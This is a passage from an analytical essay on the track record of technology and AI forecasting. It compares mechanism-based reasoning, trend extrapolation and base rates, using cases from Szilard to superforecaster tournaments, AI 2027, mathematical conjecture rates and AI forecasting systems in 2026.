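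The size of a jump also depends on which curve the researcher fits to past data. The *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But the warships used for comparison had been growing faster and faster, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Shipbuilders took about forty years to build anything larger.

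Theory was not always a better guide than the trend. In 1957 physicists explained superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. They took the theory to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. In 1987 researchers found a material that superconducted at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero.

### Allowing for the forecasts nobody remembers

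Most people who know about Szilard have never heard of the physicists whose ideas for new sources of energy came to nothing. Suppose 100 people argue from good science that a new technology is possible and only ten are right. If historians remember all ten and one in ten of the others, their books will contain ten successes and nine failures. Readers will conclude that such arguments succeed about half the time, when the true rate is 10%. Sceptics, in contrast, look less reliable than they were. People still quote Newcomb because aeroplanes fly, but few remember anyone who correctly dismissed a machine that never worked.

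Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that most arguments on the subject rely on famous examples. People who think long-range forecasting works list successes, and people who think it doesn't list failures. He looked for better evidence and commissioned a study, but concluded that it is hard to learn much from past exercises. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, few had a strong reason to be accurate, and nobody had recorded what a simple method would have predicted. Many forecasts were also too vague to grade. One of his examples is the 1964 prediction of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but that wording comes from the 1964 study's summary. The question the experts answered was precise enough to grade their forecast, which was wrong.

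The collections of forecasts are less biased than the famous stories because they include predictions that everyone has forgotten. Base-rate forecasters can learn from them that only about half of the confident forecasts of new technology came true within the stated time. But Wise found that predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, so automatic scepticism did no better. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*, an essay on over-optimism, also describes forecasts as usually too hopeful, but gives computers and mobile phones as exceptions that surprised even some of the people who built them.

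In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time span had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods came closest on the timing. They also found that forecasters dated events too late as often as too early, so there is no general rule for correcting a predicted date.

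| Forecast | Main method | Whether it was possible | When | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard on the chain reaction, 1933 | Mechanism | Right | No date | Foresaw the bomb |
| Rutherford on atomic power, 1933 | Mechanism, considering only known methods | Wrong | – | – |
| Tsiolkovsky on space travel | Mechanism | Right | Far too late until 1935 | – |
| Newcomb on aircraft, 1901 | Mechanism, considering only known machines | Wrong | – | – |
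| Wilbur Wright on aircraft, 1901 | Judgement after failed trials | Right | 48 years too late | Brothers expected an end to war |
| Bhabha on fusion, 1955 | Mechanism | Physics right, power stations unproven | Decades too early | – |
| Drexler on assemblers | Mechanism | Undecided | Too early | – |
| Gordon and Helmer's panels, 1964 | Expert judgement | Mostly right | Often decades too early | Wrong on jobs |
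| Kahn and Wiener on computing, 1967 | Judgement helped by strong trends | About 80% right by 2000 | Included in the 80% | – |
| Kahn and Wiener on other fields, 1967 | Judgement | Under about 50% right by 2000 | Included in the 50% | – |

The most famous sceptics also argued from mechanisms, so the table can't be read as a simple comparison of mechanisms with precedent. Rutherford and Newcomb each showed that one way of doing something would fail and concluded that every way would. The superconductor theorists made the same mistake. Showing that a technology is impossible is harder than showing that it is possible, because a forecaster has to rule out every route, including those nobody has thought of, instead of finding one that works. That difference doesn't depend on which stories historians chose to remember.

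Reasoning about mechanisms is the best guide to whether something can be done, particularly when only one or two measurable quantities remain unknown, but it is a poor guide to dates, which also depend on money and on obstacles nobody has met yet. Measured trends predict dates better, as long as people keep funding the work. Base rates are most useful as a check on confidence, and would have improved Bhabha's forecast and Kahn and Wiener's.

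None of the methods has a good record of predicting a technology's effects. Wise found that people predicted effects significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. Forecasting AGI means predicting a technology, but transformative AI is defined by its effects, so forecasting it means predicting those effects.

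## How each kind of forecast has done on AI

People have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it roughly 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whichever decade the forecaster was writing in, so these dates contain little information about AI.

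Armstrong and Sotala also concluded, because of a spreadsheet error, that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. They had used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date instead of whether the forecaster was an expert. AI Impacts noticed the error, and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged it.

More fundamentally, the early record can't contain a success, because until AGI exists, every predicted date that has passed is wrong and any correct prediction is for a date still to come. A sceptic could point to an unbroken run of failures even on the day before AGI arrived. Forecasts of smaller things, such as test scores and revenue, are more informative because some of them come true.

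In 2019 Open Philanthropy paid for a set of such questions on Metaculus. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of 111 that had clear answers by then. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the forecasts showed no bias overall. They were also not very good, averaging 0.70 on a scale where zero means treating every possible value as equally likely, compared with 2.17 for similar questions across the site. Prieto doubts that all the questions measured AI progress, since one of the computing measures mostly covered supercomputers that run scientific simulations.

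### A tournament just before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on existential risk ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that superforecasters and AI experts had assigned to four AI results that occurred. The last column divides the AI experts' figure by the superforecasters'.

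| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

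Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. Their product is about 65, but the same improvements in language models drove all four results, so a factor of three or four is easier to defend. The experts did better on AI but still not well, since they gave an average probability of 25% to four events that all happened.

Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. One reason may be that the superforecasters expected less from new technology in general, which helped them on climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the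 experts. Scepticism about new technology made forecasts more accurate for hydrogen and carbon removal but less accurate for AI, and forecasters could not have used that general scepticism to tell in advance where it would help.

In a rare direct comparison of methods, the institute also tested the tournament's forecasters against two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

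That is a good result for trend extrapolation, though the questions covered subjects from nuclear weapons to hydrogen as well as AI. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a lot, so its good average came from other subjects.

The participants also forecast some of the inputs to Cotra's biological anchors model. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into the model and got a median of about 2080 for transformative AI, whereas Cotra's own median by then was 2040. One of the superforecasters' major inputs was already wrong in 2022, the year they forecast it. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million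 to train that year, more than they expected the most expensive training run to cost in 2024.

### What the forecasters wrote down

The tournament's teams had to summarise their reasoning in writing, and those summaries don't support the simple conclusion that the superforecasters used base rates and that base rates failed.

Hadshar lists about a dozen arguments that teams gave for late dates. Only one clearly uses a base rate, which is that past predictions about AI have usually been too optimistic. One team thought its members disagreed mainly because some were "projecting from very recent trends" while others took a long view, remembering about 75 years of optimistic predictions. Most of the other arguments were about causes: larger models might stop improving, training data might run out, wars or regulation might intervene, or the last few percent of the problem might take most of the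 effort, as with driverless cars. One team passed on the suggestion that we live in a simulation whose makers would stop us from building AGI. Another cited Davidson's estimate of 8% by 2036, which it had found in a summary by Karnofsky.

These summaries cover the questions about AGI dates, computing power and AI risk, but not those about the benchmarks or the Olympiad, and Hadshar doesn't separate the superforecasters' arguments from the experts'. They therefore don't show how a superforecaster arrived at 2.3% for an Olympiad gold medal.

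Forecasters could just as easily have chosen a base rate that gave a higher number. One team pointed out that AI researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than people expected. A forecaster who used earlier AI benchmarks as the reference class would have expected scores to rise quickly, while one who used earlier predictions about AI would have expected progress to fall short. Both classes were relevant, so this is an example of the reference class problem in which the outcome is known.

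The superforecasters' numbers also don't look like they came from a single method. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a median chance of 3.8% that world output would, by 2070, jump in one year to at least 15% above its previous peak. They gave the same event a 3% chance by 2100, though allowing thirty more years can't make it less likely. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 13%, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arise within the next fifty years.

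Nearly all the evidence on AI forecasts compares groups of people, such as superforecasters, experts, executives and the public. People in the same group reason in different ways, so a group's accuracy doesn't show which kind of forecast works better. Apart from the two mechanical rules, the tournament has the same weakness.

### The forecasts made since 2024

People who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. A group of 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter, forecast at the end of 2024 where several measures would stand a year later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results.

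| Measure | Late 2024 | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
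| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The starting figures for three of these include o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Before o3, the best FrontierMath score was 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that o3 had already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 from people who answered before the announcement. The nearly perfect median of 40% therefore depends heavily on late answers, and the earlier answers were out of date within weeks.

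Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because some of them ignored the existing trend and reasoned that the test sounded hard. They also underestimated revenue, though many did extend a trend of two- or threefold growth a year. The survey's revenue figure was out of date, and actual growth was nearly fivefold. Even from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, threefold growth would have given only $19 billion.

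About half the respondents expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, and they predicted the benchmarks no better than those who expected this later. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the settled questions did not correlate with their estimates of long-term risks. A forecaster's accuracy over a year is therefore poor evidence about whether to trust their date for AGI. Someone can expect high benchmark scores next year and still think, as Erdil does, that such benchmarks measure only part of what AGI requires.

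In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, but AI experts had underestimated it too. Todd reported that he had made the same mistake. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the panel he belonged to. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

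He attributes part of the error to misreading the curve. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but if scores are doubling, it is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees 2% one year and 4% the next will expect 12% four years later if they add two points a year, but 64% if they keep doubling. The doubling has to slow as scores approach 100%, but by then the forecast that adds two points a year is far too low.

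Todd found that only the leaders of AI companies had been too optimistic, and not by much. He suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's site tracking prominent public predictions, shows a much worse record for them. It had settled five predictions by August, and four had failed because progress was slower than predicted, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Some of the disagreement comes from the scoring. If an executive promises something in six months and it takes 15, the ledger records a miss, but the delay is within Todd's range. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are also a very small and unusual sample.

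Todd's ranking is not a reliable measure of skill, because it covers one period of unusually fast AI progress, when anyone who always expects fast progress would do well. Executives also have a financial incentive to be optimistic. They would have to predict a slowdown correctly too to show that their forecasts reflect knowledge.

### Two scenarios

Kokotajlo has written two detailed scenarios, and some of the dates in them have now passed. Both combine trends, such as the growth of training runs, with reasoning about what companies would do as their models improved.

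Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* during a weekend workshop in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Nardo checked its claims and found that most of the technical ones had come true. Kokotajlo expected language models to become chatbots, then to reason by writing notes to themselves, and then to act as agents. He also expected the largest training run of 2024 to use around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and companies to earn enough by 2023 to recoup the cost of training runs above $100 million.

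Kokotajlo's political and cultural predictions mostly failed. He expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet divided into separate ideological systems, such as one for Christians. In an interview he conceded that he had "basically missed" on propaganda and was probably wrong about persuasion. He could reasonably infer that cheap, fluent text would make propaganda cheaper, but not how much of it people would produce or whether readers would care.

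*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, has been graded more exactly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a pace for each quantity, with 100% meaning that events were keeping up with the scenario. In February the overall pace was about 65%, so 12 months of the scenario's progress had taken over 18 months. By July, more data had raised the estimate to about 75%. At that pace, events were roughly four months behind the scenario fifteen months after publication. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, by comparison, was more than three years too late.

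Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and some of the grades depend on choices they made. If they had averaged the individual predictions in February without first grouping them by category, the result would have been 75% instead of 65%. METR's time horizon (how long a task AI can complete) was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of their 2025 model but at 66% of the pace on their published graph, because that graph contained an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, but its $500 billion valuation came about four months late. The best model scored 74.5% on SWE-Bench Verified by the middle of 2025, below the predicted 85%.

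The political forecasts again did worse. The scenario had China bringing its AI companies and computing power together under central control by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

The most important predictions in *AI 2027*, that AI would rapidly take over AI research and that superintelligence would follow, were not yet due when Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it. These events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, or from about August 2027 to the end of 2028 at 75%. These dates assume that the pace stays constant, and whether it will is what the forecasters disagree about. The dates also predate METR's November report on Anthropic, which led the group to expect faster progress.

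### Where nothing much happened

The least dramatic forecasts did well, including those that assumed economic growth would stay as steady as it had been. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and according to Todd it hasn't had one.

But this success does little to distinguish the rival views, because people who expected AGI soon had mostly predicted the same thing. Todd, who thought there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, also wrote that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. The questions that could distinguish the views will be settled in 2030, when the institute will check the tournament's forecasts for the share of people in work across rich countries and software's share of American GDP. It will also check whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance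 and AI experts 9%.

### How often mathematicians settle a conjecture

Mathematics is the clearest case of a base rate that stopped working. Bergal, in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, used a list of conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, with the dates on which mathematicians proposed them and settled them. The list was last updated in 2020. The share still open falls by half about every 117 years, at a steady rate *r* that satisfies

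*e*^(−117*r*) = ½

so *r* = ln 2 / 117 = 0.0059, or about 1 in 170 a year. Bergal warns that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, and that famous conjectures may be harder than most.

If conjectures are settled at a steady rate, an old one is no more likely to be settled next year than a new one. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. At this rate, it had a 37% chance of still being open at the start of 2026, so its long survival was not surprising. The chance that anyone would settle it during 2026 was 0.6%.

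The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, six of which were open when the year began. At Bergal's rate, the chance that at least one of the six is solved is 1 − *e*^(−6 × 0.0059), or 3.5%, in a given year and 50% within about twenty years.

Forecasts of when AI would solve such a problem were mostly later than that or not much earlier:

- In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem of the Millennium kind, as Todd reports.
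- On a question that opened in October 2024, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. The AI had to work independently and the solution had to appear in a journal.
- In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040.
- Todd himself gave 7% by December 2027.

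In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that AI was helping mathematicians do months of work in a day, but that no single result was yet a "world-beating breakthrough". In September AI solved a Millennium problem, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In November Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The first version of the proof was 17.4 million lines long in the proof-checking language Lean, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

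One proof at odds of 1 in 170 could be luck, especially since nobody picked the Riemann hypothesis as the test in advance. Solutions to two of the six Millennium problems in one year are much harder to attribute to luck, because the chance of two or more at the old rate is about 1 in 1,900. The old rate described how quickly people settle conjectures, and no capable AI had ever worked on the conjectures on Bergal's list. Yudkowsky described this situation in 2008, where a record is sound until a new cause starts producing the events.

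Starting from December 2024, Bergal's base rate gives even odds of a Millennium solution by about 2044, ten years before the researchers' median, so trusting base rates may not have been their mistake. The two dates aren't strictly comparable, because Bergal's covers solutions by anyone, human or machine. Still, a forecaster using that rate, and knowing only that AI would soon be doing the mathematics, would have been less wrong than the AI researchers.

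Forecasting from trends did better, but it still required reasoning about mechanisms. FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 94% in less than two years, and people who extrapolated from them could expect AI to solve hard problems. Todd had followed the scores closely but still gave only 7% in his forecast about the Riemann hypothesis, because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. He was right to ask whether the first skill would lead to the second, which the trend alone couldn't show, but he got the answer wrong.

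Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthrough, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but among thousands of public forecasts about AI, a few will be right about almost anything, so one success can't show that his method is reliable.

Base rates in mathematics may also be unusually easy for AI to overturn. Computers can check proofs, so AI can practise on a great many problems and everyone can know at once when it has succeeded. Base rates for new drugs or power stations depend on trials and construction that take years, however clever the designer is. The collapse of the conjecture rate is therefore strong evidence against relying on base rates for intellectual work, but weaker evidence against relying on them elsewhere.

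### AI as the forecaster

AI systems now make forecasts. In July 2026, several were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, according to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The human forecasts were last collected in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on newer questions. In August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

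In the most direct contest, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a lead that could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). A year earlier the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot.

Trend extrapolation correctly predicted when these systems would arrive. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that people who extended the trend line on the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark had long expected AI to beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts that the statistician Nate Silver had expected this to take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

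Almost all the questions in these contests are ordinary ones about elections, prices and conflicts that resolve within weeks or months. Some concern one-off events, which the institute regards as the better test of judgement, but even an unusual election belongs to a class with many past cases. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that both top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Bergal's rate gives a little under 2% for any solution, by humans or AI, in half a year, so they had adjusted in the right direction but not nearly far enough. To get from Bergal's rate to even odds, they would have needed to assign the evidence from AI's recent progress a likelihood ratio of about 55.

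AI forecasters are also less proven on conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), which matter most for policy. When the institute tested such questions about a year ago, AI did significantly worse on them than on unconditional ones. Researchers there are now using Freeciv, a strategy game in which a player builds a civilisation, to test whether AI can forecast the effects of a decision. They can replay a saved game as often as they like with one thing changed, and so measure the effect of the change. They can't do that with the real economy, and the game includes only technologies that its designers already knew about.
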